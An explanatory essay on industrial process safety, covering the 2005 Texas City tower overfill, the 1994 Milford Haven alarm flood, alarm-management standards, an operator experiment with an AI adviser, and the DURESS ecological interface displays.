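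With nothing leaving the tower, a feed of 20,000 barrels a day raised the liquid level about 38 feet an hour. The tower's inside diameter was 12.5 feet, so its cross-section was about 123 square feet and each foot of height held about 918 gallons. At 42 gallons to the barrel, the feed was 583 gallons a minute, enough to raise the level 0.64 feet a minute.

Between 9:51 and 11:16 the feed added 54 feet of liquid to the 13.3 feet already in the tower. The total of 67 feet matches the CSB's figure for 11:16.

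The board operator had less accurate numbers. He believed the level had started at 8.9 feet, and the outlet meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day even though the valve was shut. With that reading, he would have calculated a net inflow of 15,900 barrels a day, or 30 feet an hour. The table gives the level in feet by each method, assuming the flows stayed at their 10:10 values.

| Time | Transmitter | Balance from the operator's figures | Balance from the true starting level and no outflow | CSB estimate |
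|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 13 | 13 |
| 11:16 | 8.7 | 52 | 67 | 67 |
| 11:50 | 8.4 | 69 | 89 | 98 |
| 12:42 | 8.0 | 95 | 122 | 140 |

The last two columns diverge mainly because the simple balance leaves out expansion. The CSB calculated that the liquid in the tower at 1:13 would have stood at 143 feet if cold, and that heating raised it to 161 feet, not counting the vapour bubbles.

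Even with the wrong starting level and the false outflow, the balance disagrees with the transmitter almost immediately. At 30 feet an hour, ten minutes of feed would have covered the transmitter's entire 5-foot span. By 10:10, three hours before the relief valves opened, the level calculated from the operator's own figures was about 18 feet, twice the height of the transmitter's upper limit.

Someone doing this calculation at 10:10 might reasonably have assumed that the missing liquid was filling pipes and heat exchangers, since the board operator thought they were empty. That assumption would have been harder to defend by 11:16, when nearly 50,000 gallons had gone in, about a third of the tower's capacity.

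### What the operator's screens showed

The control system showed the flows into and out of the unit on different pages. The page the board operator was using showed the heavy and light products leaving the unit but not the feed coming in, and the system did not calculate a balance. The CSB concluded that this layout hid the imbalance and made it seem less important. It wanted both flows on one page, with a calculation of the total liquid in the unit. British investigators had recommended similar summaries in 1997, after the accident at the Milford Haven refinery.

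The operator could have kept the feed page and the product page open together, although he was also running two other process units from the same desk. The desk had eight monitors, four of which could each be divided into four windows, and he could choose what to show in those 16 windows.

Showing the flows in and out side by side might not have been enough, because the operator already knew that feed was going in and that he had closed the outlet. An imbalance is normal early in a start-up, when operators have to fill the equipment before anything can come out. The operator needed to know how much liquid had accumulated and how that compared with the size of the tower. A line on the screen reading "50,000 gallons added since 9:51, calculated level 67 feet" would have given him new information.

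The start-up procedure did not call for a material balance or explain how to calculate one. BP's training did not cover why this calculation mattered, and neither the training nor the emergency shutdown procedures gave operators adequate guidance on an overfilled tower.

### How much the procedures and the crew explain

BP's investigators put more weight on the crew. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company's final report named its staff's failure to follow procedures as a critical factor in the explosion.

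BP was right that the procedure would have worked. The faulty transmitter never read below 78 per cent that day, so an automatic controller set to hold the level at 50 per cent would have kept opening the outlet valve all morning. This would have drained the tower even though the transmitter was wrong.

But crews had been deviating from the procedure for years. In 15 of the 19 start-ups that the CSB examined, the level went above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level exceeded the high-level alarm point 65 times, for a total of more than 50 hours, and the low-level alarm came on nine times, for about five hours. Managers could have seen this in the plant's computer records, but they investigated none of the earlier start-ups.

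Operators kept the level high because it swung widely during start-ups, and if it dropped too far, the furnace would lose its flow and could be damaged. They had been taught about this danger, and the furnace would shut down automatically if it lost flow. Nothing would shut off the feed when the level was too high, and BP's safe operating limits for the tower did not include a maximum level. Telling operators more firmly to follow a procedure that did not account for the swings seems unlikely to have changed how they ran the tower.

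### Fatigue, staffing and maintenance

The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB calculated a sleep debt of 43.5 hours and judged that fatigue had probably contributed to the accident, partly because the crew kept trying to relieve the pressure without asking what was causing it. The evidence is indirect. The high level was routine, so fatigue isn't needed to explain it, but fatigue may help explain why nobody asked where three hours of feed had gone.

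The board operator was also short of help. BP had estimated that running his three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions, without a start-up. A 2001 review had called for two board operators at every start-up, but managers did not apply this to the raffinate section. The one supervisor on duty who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and no one with his experience replaced him. A second person at the desk might have noticed the closed outlet without relying on any instrument.

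Operators had reported before the start-up that the level transmitter and sight glass needed repair. BP replaced the leaking valves that had prevented the repairs but put off fixing the transmitter until after the start-up. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the procedure to record the checks as complete.

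The CSB found years of cost-cutting behind these decisions. BP had ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs in 1999, and the refinery's training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. Trainers had asked for simulators and been refused. The CSB named the failures of BP's board, senior executives and refinery managers as the root causes, and did not list the display among them. That seems to explain why so many defences were weak at once, but it is less useful for choosing between repairs, since any of several would have prevented this overflow.

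In Digital Refining's *Fundamentals of refinery safety*, an engineer who had worked for Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, blames the accident on both operators who did not understand their level and flow instruments and engineers who departed from good design practice. The two faults are connected, since the design relied on operators knowing how a submerged displacer behaves, which is a lot to expect of them.

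### What a better display could have done with a faulty sensor

A mass balance would have been useful at Texas City because it relied on flow meters instead of the broken level transmitter. However, one of those meters was also wrong.

The outlet meter's error probably looked small in normal running. Digital Refining's article describes a type of meter that should read zero when isolated but instead settles at some value B. The correct flow is then √(A² − B²), where A is the reading in service. Shortly before the restart, the outlet meter showed 12,000 barrels a day with the valve open and 4,300 after the operator closed it. If it was a meter of this type, the true flow at the higher reading was about 11,200, an error of 7 per cent. Once the valve was shut, the entire reading was false.

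Over the 188 minutes before liquid actually began to leave the tower, the false outflow reading would have made a balance display show a level about 24 feet too low, but the display would still have shown over 100 feet.

Balances are much less reliable over longer periods because small errors accumulate. If both flows are actually 20,000 barrels a day but one meter reads 2 per cent high, the calculated level drifts by about three-quarters of a foot an hour, and within a single shift the error exceeds the transmitter's whole span. Operators would have to reset the calculation regularly against an accurate level gauge. A running total can therefore expose a large imbalance over a few hours, as when a start-up goes wrong, but it is a poor replacement for the gauge in steady operation.

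Operators face a harder problem when the balance and the gauge don't match. The liquid might be leaking, or the feed meter or the gauge might be wrong. The balance alone can't show which, a weakness that researchers have studied with a simulated plant called DURESS. The operator at Texas City would have had to weigh an unfamiliar calculation against a plausible gauge reading and a second alarm that had not sounded, and he might have trusted the gauge. But he could have acted safely without identifying the fault, because stopping the feed was the right response in all three cases.

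An automatic cut-off would not have depended on an operator's judgment, and the CSB counted the lack of one among the refinery's failures. How well it worked would have depended on the sensor that triggered it. The separate high-level switch was independent of the transmitter, but it had jammed. A cut-off triggered by the transmitter at 72 per cent would have worked, but it would also have interrupted most of the earlier start-ups, and crews who routinely exceeded that level would have had good reason to bypass it. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tower, which the CSB suggested as a possible addition, would have been more informative. By 11:16 the liquid's weight alone would have added about 19 psi there.

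### After the explosion

In a recommendation addressed only to Texas City, the CSB asked the refinery to fit its distillation towers with several level indicators and suitable automatic controls, and to configure control-room displays "to clearly indicate material balance for distillation towers".

Operators overfilled vessels at other refineries after Texas City. In December 2005, during a start-up at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, they overfilled a distillation tower, again with the outlet valve closed. A newly installed level transmitter had failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces. BP's investigators recommended adding another level indicator and repairing two broken pressure indicators. In the 2022 accident at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, according to AIHA, board operators responding to an upset let liquid naphtha fill a vessel that normally held only vapour. When they drained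 it, the naphtha formed the cloud that caught fire. The CSB's (2025) digest of the Texas City case cites the Toledo investigation.

These accidents show that the hazard persisted after the recommendation, but not how many plants changed their displays. There is slightly more evidence about automatic level control. Charles Herzog, a retired chemical engineer, observes that most refinery and petrochemical vessels still rely on a standard automatic loop to control their level. He points out in *Use Standard Material Balance Equations for Critical Level Control Applications* that a large change in feed can still overfill a vessel under this kind of control. He proposes building the material balance into the controller to limit how much liquid can accumulate.

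## Too many alarms at the Milford Haven refinery, 1994

Eleven years before Texas City, a crew at Texaco's refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales, also kept feeding a tower whose outlet valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators on duty received 275 alarms. The accident caused 26 minor injuries and about £48 million of damage, and it prompted much of the guidance that process plants now follow on alarms.

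### From the storm to the explosion

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the unit that first processes crude oil, and the crew shut that unit down. The storm also disturbed the units that depended on the crude unit. During the morning, operators shut down all the units in the neighbouring cracking complex except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

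The equipment still running included the debutaniser, a tower that separates butane from petrol. When its feed fell away, the level dropped and the control system closed the outlet valve to keep some liquid inside. The valve should have reopened when the feed returned. The operators' screens showed it as open, but it was stuck shut. The tower filled, and its relief valves released liquid into the flare system, which carries unwanted gas to a flame at the top of a stack.

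A drum in the flare system catches liquid before the gas reaches the flare. The refinery had changed how this drum emptied without assessing all the consequences, and the drum could no longer get rid of a large inflow. At 1:23 p.m., about five hours after the storm, liquid overflowed into the drum's corroded outlet pipe, which broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud caught fire about 110 metres away.

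The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, attributes the accident to the false valve indication, poor maintenance, the modified drum, the excessive number of alarms and the attempt to keep the unit running when the crew should have shut it down. HSE also criticized the control panel graphics for not giving an overview of the process. An operator could have found the blockage by comparing the flow into the debutaniser with the flow out, whatever the valve signal showed. But no display page showed both flows together, so the investigators asked for balance summaries, as the Chemical Safety Board did later, after Texas City.

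### Two seconds an alarm

Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* that the last 275 alarms arrived in 10.7 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds. If the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had 4.7 seconds per alarm.

Reading a line of eight words takes about two seconds. The operator then has to find the right page, check the reading against others, decide what is wrong, move a valve and wait to see whether the plant responds. The table shows how many of the 275 alarms two operators could have dealt with if they had done nothing else.

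| Time spent on each alarm | Alarms handled in 10.7 minutes | Share of the 275 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 257 | 93% |
| 10 seconds | 128 | 47% |
| 30 seconds | 43 | 16% |
| 60 seconds | 21 | 8% |

An operator can read and acknowledge an alarm in five seconds, but dealing with a simple fault that has a known response more realistically takes a minute. At that speed the operators could have examined only 21 alarms, leaving more than 250 unexamined. The alarm system did little to help them choose the right 21, because its designers had marked 87 per cent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority.

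HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* also describes a barrage of alarms lasting the full five hours. The crew at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had a quiet plant until the first alarm.

### How one fault sets off many alarms

Adhitya and colleagues simulated a depropaniser, a tower much like the one at Milford Haven. Eight of its 23 measured variables had alarms. In one scenario, the pump that returns cool liquid to the top of the tower begins to fail. With less cooling, the temperature near the top rises and sets off the first alarm. Liquid that the pump should have returned collects in a drum and sets off its level alarm. The warming then spreads down the tower and sets off four more temperature alarms. The last two alarms go off when the level at the bottom falls too low and then the pressure climbs too high.

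Each alarm is correct but covers a single variable, and the software does not record that the fourth temperature is high for the same reason as the first. On a unit with hundreds of alarms, linked to other units that share its feed and heat, the same process can produce hundreds of lines.

Fixed alarm limits make this worse. Engineers choose them for steady production, so when a crew shuts a unit down, the expected drops in flow and temperature set off low-limit alarms. A reading that hovers around its limit can also trigger the same alarm repeatedly. Engineers had a reason to limit the number of alarms on old wall panels, where each one needed its own wiring and window, but an extra alarm in a computer system costs almost nothing.

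### The remedies

HSE commissioned research which concluded that Texaco's problems were widespread in industry, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Three documents now guide efforts to fix these problems. EEMUA, an association of companies that own industrial plant, first published its guide, Publication 191, in 1999. The third edition, listed by EEMUA (2015), had a section on managing alarm overloads. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682, based largely on it, in 2014.

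The first step is rationalisation, in which operators and engineers go through the alarms one by one. Human Factors 101 recommends asking whether the plant needs the alarm, what the operator should do about it, what happens if the operator misses it, and how much time there is to respond. Alarms that call for no action should be removed, but their readings should stay on the screen. Often a few alarms account for most of those that sound. HPOG, which publishes human factors guidance for the oil and gas industry, gives the example of a plant where nine alarms made up 85 per cent of alarm activity. Some of these frequent alarms need only a short delay, or a gap between the value that starts the alarm and the value that clears it.

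A team might decide that all five temperature alarms in the depropaniser call for the same response and keep only one. The failing pump would then trigger four alarms instead of eight, one for temperature, two for level and one for pressure.

The second step is to prioritise each remaining alarm by how bad the consequence would be and how soon it would occur. The usual target, which Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* attributes to EEMUA and ISA, is 5 per cent high, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven reflected the priorities in the system as a whole, about 239 of them were high priority, one every 2.7 seconds. At 5 per cent there would have been 14, one every 46 seconds, and two operators could have looked at each of them.

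The third technique is suppression by plant state. The software works out from valve positions, pump signals or an operator's entry whether a unit is running, starting up or shut down, and holds back alarms that are normal in that state. For instance, a stopped pump need not set off a low-flow alarm. Some systems delete the alarm, some move it to a second list, and some leave it on the main list at a lower priority.

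Finally, the plant measures the result against targets for each operator. The figures in ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 are nearly the same.

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average in steady operation | about 1 alarm in ten minutes, 2 at most |
| Peak | no more than 10 in ten minutes |
| Time spent in alarm floods | under 1 per cent |

In its guidance, the IChemE Safety Centre, a process safety body run by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm flood as starting when the rate passes ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when it drops below five. Milford Haven's final rate was about 257 alarms in ten minutes. In 2022, when all three documents had been available for years, the rate at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo reached 281.

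The limit of ten has some experimental support. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes a study in which students did almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but markedly worse at twenty. Grouping the alarms by priority improved their performance at twenty by about 40 per cent. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, thought the result contradicted EEMUA's view that ten alarms every ten minutes is very likely to be unacceptable. The result and EEMUA's view are compatible if EEMUA's figure is an average for a whole shift, during which operators also have to run the plant.

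### A simulated formaldehyde plant with an AI adviser

These remedies are usually tested by counting alarms, because a plant can do that without staging an emergency. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, instead measured whether people kept a plant safe. They divided 92 people into four groups of 23 and gave each successive group more help.

The first group had an all-white alarm list and a paper booklet of procedures. The second had the same booklet, but its alarms were coloured red, orange and yellow by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth also had an AI adviser, which combined a probabilistic model of the plant's faults with a program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The adviser detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and suggested a shortened procedure suited to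 the situation. Participants could follow its suggestions, use the ordinary procedures or do both.

The 2025 paper describes the second group's help as alarm rationalisation that filtered out non-critical alarms. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) also expected rationalisation to filter out such alarms, but their description of the alarm design gives only one difference between the two versions, colour-coding by priority. The experiment therefore seems to have tested the second remedy, priorities, but not the first or third.

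The simulated plant made formaldehyde from methanol and air and had 80 alarms. Each participant faced three faults in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the automatic control of pressure in the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, cooling in the heat recovery section failed, causing a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until 18 minutes after the first alarm, when a field operator was assumed to have repaired the cooling.

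The simulator recorded how quickly participants acted and recovered the plant, how closely their settings matched the procedure, how many alarms came on, how many they acknowledged or silenced, and the plant's final state. Participants also rated their workload and awareness. The 2025 analysis covers 87 of the 92 participants.

In the first fault, nearly everyone succeeded whatever help they had. In the first two faults, the fourth group, which had the AI adviser, reacted and recovered the plant sooner than the third group and had fewer alarms. In the second fault, the fourth group's settings were also more accurate and the consequences less serious. But the two groups' failure rates did not differ detectably in either fault, so the adviser mainly sped up work that people could already do.

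In the flood, the adviser's group acknowledged more alarms than the third group but did no better on any other measure. The colours produced the clearest gain. The second group failed less often than the first (p = 0.034, meaning a difference at least that large would occur about 3 times in 100 if the colours had no effect) and kept the reactor under control for longer. The paper treats the longer time as a drawback because it labels the measure "response time", but in the third fault the measure is how long the participant lasted before the temperature shot up.

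Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. A Bayesian network represented how outcomes varied with combinations of conditions, and a logistic regression added up weighted factors.

| Group | Second fault, network | Alarm flood, network | Alarm flood, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 52% | 38% |
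| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| The same with the AI adviser | 91% | 31% | 45% |

For the flood, the network ranks coloured alarms with paper first and the AI adviser third, while the regression ranks the adviser first. The regression's order is largely a result of giving the group number, one to four, a single weight. If the fourth group does better than the first, the model has to rank the second and third in order between them. The network can fit any order, so its ranking is more believable. But its estimates don't quite match the raw comparison either. With 21 people in each group, success rates of 36 and 31 per cent would give a p-value well above the 0.176 from the test on the raw failures.

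The 2025 paper suggests that printed procedures may have helped in the flood because they are simple and familiar. Another possible reason is that the on-screen procedures shared a display with the alarm list, so people reading a procedure had less attention for new alarms. The third group did acknowledge fewer alarms than the second in the flood.

Most of the participants were master's students in chemical engineering, who watched a five-minute video and then had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant. Experienced operators might benefit less from the colours, because they already know which alarms matter, or more from the adviser, because they could judge its suggestions. The alarm flood always came last, so its difficulty can't be separated from the effects of practice or tiredness. The researchers also made 96 comparisons between groups, and about five would pass the usual 0.05 threshold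 by chance. The adviser's gains in speed were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the colours' effect on failures might be due to chance.

The awareness measurements are also flawed. Early in each fault, a researcher asked participants which of two named alarms they should check first, which pointed them to the alarms that mattered. According to the 2024 paper, the AI group was instead asked about the adviser and its suggestion, so the group's answers can't show whether relying on the adviser left people knowing less about the plant.

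### Fewer alarms and better diagnosis

In the formaldehyde study, the number of alarms was the strongest single predictor of failure in the network. This may not be evidence for cutting alarms, because poor control may have caused the alarms. A participant who lets the reactor overheat sets off more alarms than one who controls it. The colour results also weaken the case for cutting alarms, since the first two groups had similar numbers of alarms in the flood. If the colours helped, they did so by making the important alarms easier to find.

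The same difficulty affects the study's larger aim of detecting operators in trouble from records that plants already keep. The network classified 89.5 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with about 72 per cent for always guessing success. But it used totals from the whole session, including how long a participant had lasted in the flood, which is close to being the outcome itself. A warning system would have to predict the outcome while the operator could still recover.

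In a direct test of diagnosis, Adhitya and colleagues showed some participants ordinary alarms and others ordinary alarms plus a forecast of those expected within seconds. Both groups then chose the cause from a list. The forecasts led to quicker diagnoses but not more accurate ones.

In the simulations, loss of hot oil to the tower's heater and fouling of that heater produced the same alarms in the same order, and could be told apart only by a flow reading that had no alarm. Loss of cooling water and a fouled condenser could not be told apart, because the plant had no meter on the cooling water. Showing the alarms sooner, or fewer of them, would not have added the missing information. Showing fewer might even have removed useful information, because the failing pump and the loss of feed each had a distinctive sequence of alarms, and the four temperature alarms dropped in the example above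 were part of the pump's sequence.

Professional operators can often work around a poor alarm display when they have other information. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, ran six two-person crews of nuclear operators through sixteen trials each. They varied the type of display, how many alarms the software removed, and whether it hid the less important ones or ranked them lower. Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively, and the alarm design made little difference to plant performance, awareness or workload. O'Hara and colleagues attributed this to generally good alarm systems, displays rich in other information, and crews who changed how they searched. Six crews are too few to reveal a modest effect, and the operators' ratings showed that they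 did notice differences between the designs.

Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* reports a trial in which 45 console operators handled simulated alarm floods. How well a display worked depended partly on the strategy operators used to work through the alarm list.

Fewer alarms would still have helped at Milford Haven by giving the crew time. An operator who has 46 seconds for each alarm, rather than two, can look up a flow. What the operators found would have depended on the rest of the display.

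### What suppression can hide

Removing an alarm that never needs a response carries little risk. Suppression is riskier because the software hides alarms that matter at other times, based on its estimate of the plant's state. That estimate depends on sensors and valve signals that may themselves be faulty.

Suppose the debutaniser at Milford Haven had a low-flow alarm on its outlet, and software suppressed that alarm whenever the valve was shut. The control system registered the valve as open, so the alarm would have appeared, and the lack of flow through a supposedly open valve would have been an excellent clue. Suppose instead that the software hid the alarms expected after a storm interrupted the feed. Low flow out of the tower is one of the expected effects, so the software would have hidden the clue. The storm did explain most of the alarms that morning, which made it easy to miss a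 second fault with similar symptoms.

At Texas City, a rule suppressing the low-outflow alarm while the tower filled would have been sensible for the first few minutes but dangerous for the next three hours. Engineers can put a time limit on such a rule, or cancel it once a calculated volume has entered the tower. Moving suppressed alarms to a second list preserves the information, but a crew is unlikely to read that list during an alarm flood. Air traffic controllers have a similar problem with conflict alerts, which come so often that a controller may discount one that matters.

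HSE's report also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. At Milford Haven, an independent level switch that stopped the feed to a full debutaniser would have worked without an operator having to find the right alarm among 275.

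## DURESS: a laboratory test of displays that show mass and energy balances

After the explosions at Milford Haven and Texas City, investigators asked for displays that compare what goes into a vessel with what comes out. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, had already designed one for DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a small simulated process that stores and heats water. Their display showed the balance of heat as well as the balance of water. Over the next two decades, researchers used DURESS and two later versions to test whether people run a process better when they can see these balances.

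### The simulated plant

DURESS has two water tanks. The operator has to keep one at 40°C and the other at 20°C, with enough water in each to supply an outside demand. Two feedwater streams, each with a pump and three valves, can each feed either tank or both. Each tank also has a heater, so the operator has ten controls.

All ten act after a delay, and their effects take even longer to reach other parts of the system. Heating an empty tank and letting a tank overflow both cause damage.

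The two goals also interfere with each other. Suppose a tank holds 500 litres at 40°C and the operator adds 500 litres of feedwater at 10°C. The temperature drops to 25°C, and the operator has to heat the water again. Adding heat does not change the volume, so it is better to settle the volume first and the temperature afterwards. In an earlier experiment by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak on a similar process, most people took 12 attempts to discover this.

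Because the tanks share pipes, opening a valve for one can change the flow to the other. Giving each tank its own stream would prevent this, but a blocked pump would then cut off a tank completely. With shared pipes, the operator can send water round the blockage.

### Ecological interface design

Vicente and Rasmussen built the DURESS display to demonstrate a general method, ecological interface design. The name comes from the ecological psychology of James Gibson, an American psychologist who held that people directly see what their surroundings allow them to do, such as sit on a surface, without first measuring and calculating. Control-room operators cannot see heat accumulating in a steel tank, so the display has to make it visible.

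Vicente and Rasmussen borrow the psychologist Sverker Runeson's comparison between a ruler and a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area of a flat shape directly. Someone with a ruler can find the area too, but only by knowing the formula and doing the arithmetic. A conventional display is like the ruler. To show how awkward such a display can be, they imagine a person tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms while watching 15 meters that give the positions of the laces, arms and shoe along three axes. The person would find it very hard to spot a broken lace.

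Designers can't foresee every event, so Vicente and Rasmussen base a display's content on a description of the plant itself. They use the abstraction hierarchy, which Rasmussen had developed at the Danish laboratory, to describe the same plant at five levels. For each item, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means of achieving it. The table shows the five levels for DURESS.

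| Level | What it contains in DURESS | How the new display shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Tanks at 40°C and 20°C, demand met | Targets marked on the temperature and demand scales |
| Abstract function | Conservation of mass and energy | Balance graphics |
| Generalized function | Supplying, storing, heating and removing water | Bars for the flow in each pipe and the heat from each heater |
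| Physical function | Valves, pumps and heaters, and their settings | Pointers on scales, and on/off labels on the pumps |
| Physical form | Where the components are | Their positions in the diagram |

A mimic display of DURESS covers the top level and the bottom two. It leaves out the actual flows and the two conservation laws, the levels at which a blocked valve or a leak first appears abnormal.

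An operator can trace the effects of a fault up the hierarchy. A leaking tank, for example, disturbs the store of water, then the balances, and finally the temperature or the supply. To find a fault, the operator can start from the disturbed goal and work down through only the parts connected to it.

The method has three principles, one for each of Rasmussen's levels of behaviour. For skill-based behaviour, operators should act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's pointer to a new setting with a mouse, and the graphics should be grouped in the same way as practised movements. For rule-based behaviour, each constraint in the plant should correspond to one visible feature, so that the cues operators react to always reflect the plant's real condition. For knowledge-based behaviour, the display should present the whole hierarchy, so that operators reasoning about an unfamiliar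 event can see a correct model of the plant instead of having to remember it. Together, the principles are meant to let operators do easy tasks by eye and hand while still giving them what they need for hard ones.

The DURESS display only partly follows the first of these principles. Operators can see the state of the water balance at a glance, but they can't change it directly and have to adjust the individual valves instead.

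Vicente and Rasmussen admit that users of such a display have to trust its designer. If a fault makes a new quantity important, such as the tension in the lace after it breaks, the display may not include it. They reply that mass and energy are conserved whatever breaks, so the operator can always reason from these laws. That is true of the plant, but the display depends on instruments, which can be wrong.

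### How the balance graphic works

The display's water balance works on the same principle as the mass balance for the tower at Texas City. The display draws the inflow as a horizontal bar at the top and the outflow as a bar at the bottom, both starting from the same left-hand edge and on the same scale. A line joins their right-hand ends. If the flows are equal, the line is upright and the volume should hold steady. If the inflow is 3 kilograms a second and the outflow is 2, the top bar is longer and the line leans outward, like the side of a funnel. The horizontal distance between the line's ends, divided by the height of the figure, is proportional to the rate at which the volume should rise. A vertical scale at the side shows the volume itself.

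The energy balance has the same shape. Its top bar has a light section for the heat carried in by the feedwater and a dark one for the heat from the heater.

Between the two is a graphic that converts energy to temperature. The temperature T depends on the stored energy E and the volume V:

T = E / (ρ c V),

where ρ is the density of water and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree. A diagonal line rests on a marker that moves up and down with the water level, so the line gets steeper as the tank fills. A second line runs across from the energy scale, meets the diagonal and drops to the temperature scale. The same energy in a fuller tank meets a steeper diagonal and lands on a lower temperature. The geometry does the division.

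This is a configural display, in which several readings form one shape. It also shows why the operator should stabilize volume first. Once the water balance is steady, the diagonal stops moving, and the operator only has to raise or lower the energy until the line reaches the target.

### A worked example: a failing heater and a leak

Suppose the hot tank holds 1,000 kilograms of water at 40°C, and each second 2 kilograms flow in at 10°C and 2 kilograms flow out at 40°C. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.2 kilojoules. Counting energy from 0°C, the feedwater brings in 2 × 4.2 × 10 = 84 kilowatts and the outflow removes 2 × 4.2 × 40 = 336 kilowatts. The heater has to supply the other 252 kilowatts to keep the tank at 40°C.

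Now the heater drops to half power while its setting stays the same. Energy comes in at 84 + 126 = 210 kilowatts and leaves at 336. The energy line leans immediately, though after ten seconds the water has cooled by only 0.3°C. The diagonal doesn't move because the volume hasn't changed, so the operator can ignore the water side. On the energy side, the dark section of the bar has shrunk, but the heater's pointer hasn't moved.

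A leak looks different. Suppose half a litre of water a second escapes, unmetered, through a crack in the tank. Both balance lines stay upright because the metered flows still match, but the water level beside them falls by 30 litres a minute when the upright lines indicate that it should be steady. The temperature stays at 40°C, because the escaping water takes away only the heat it already holds and the heater still supplies what the metered flow needs. An operator who watched only the temperature and the supply to the customer would see nothing wrong until the tank was nearly empty, about 33 minutes later, with the heater still on.

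The table shows what the display would read five minutes after each of these faults if nobody intervened. It also includes two instrument faults: a level gauge whose reading drifts down by 30 litres a minute even though the tank isn't leaking, and an inflow meter that still reads 2 kilograms a second after the true flow has fallen to 1.5.

| Cause | Water (litres) | Temperature (°C) | Energy in (kW) | Energy out (kW) | Stored energy (megajoules) |
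|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1,000 | 40.0 | 336 | 336 | 168 |
| Heater at half power | 1,000 | 33.2 | 210 | 279 | 140 |
| Leak | 850 | 40.0 | 336 | 336 | 143 |
| Level gauge drifting down | 850 | 40.0 | 336 | 336 | 143 |
| Inflow meter reading too high | 850 | 43.9 | 336 | 368 | 157 |

The failing heater and the leak reduce the stored energy by nearly the same amount, but the diagonal distinguishes them. With either a leak or a bad inflow meter, the level sinks while the line is upright, so the water balance alone can't tell which fault has occurred. The energy balance can distinguish them because the tank warms up when less cold water comes in than the meter shows.

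But a leak and a drifting level gauge produce identical rows. No instrument measures stored energy directly, so the display calculates it from the level and the temperature, and an error in the level reading causes a proportional error in the energy figure. To tell a leak from a faulty gauge, the operator would have to check a second gauge or send someone to check the floor for a leak.

Vicente and Rasmussen give a simpler case, in which the operator has set a valve open but the valve is blocked. The pointer shows the setting, and the bar beside it shows no flow. A flow bar beside the debutaniser's outlet valve would have shown the blockage at Milford Haven in the same way.

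### What happened when people used it

*Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design* (Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita, 1995) describes two early experiments on the method's central claim, that operators solve problems better with a display that shows a plant's functions as well as its physical parts. The larger studies used DURESS II, which participants controlled in real time, and compared the balance display with a mimic that showed the components, their settings and the goal variables.

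In *Inducing Effective Operator Control Through Ecological Interface Design* (1996), Pawlak and Vicente had people practise on one display or the other for about a month. The two groups did equally well in normal operation. When the researchers introduced faults, the group with the balance display noticed them sooner and diagnosed them more accurately.

Participants also did a second task at the same time. The mimic competed more with verbal tasks and the balance display more with spatial ones, as expected if the mimic's users were reasoning in words and numbers and the balance display's users were judging shapes.

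Pawlak and Vicente also found a weakness in the new display, which showed the current state of the balances but not their history. An upright line with a sinking level is a clue only if the operator notices the level sinking. An operator who looks up after ten minutes may not know where the level was before, as with the drain tank at Three Mile Island.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1995) describes a later six-month experiment. Participants started up, adjusted and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Overall, those using the balance display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for their effects faster. At the end, each group switched to the other's display.

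The group averages hid large differences between individuals, and the experiment had only six participants, three on each display. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if all three users of the balance display had beaten all three users of the mimic, luck in assigning people to groups would have produced that result one time in 20. Six months of practice allowed each person's performance to be measured very well, but it could not make up for the small number of people.

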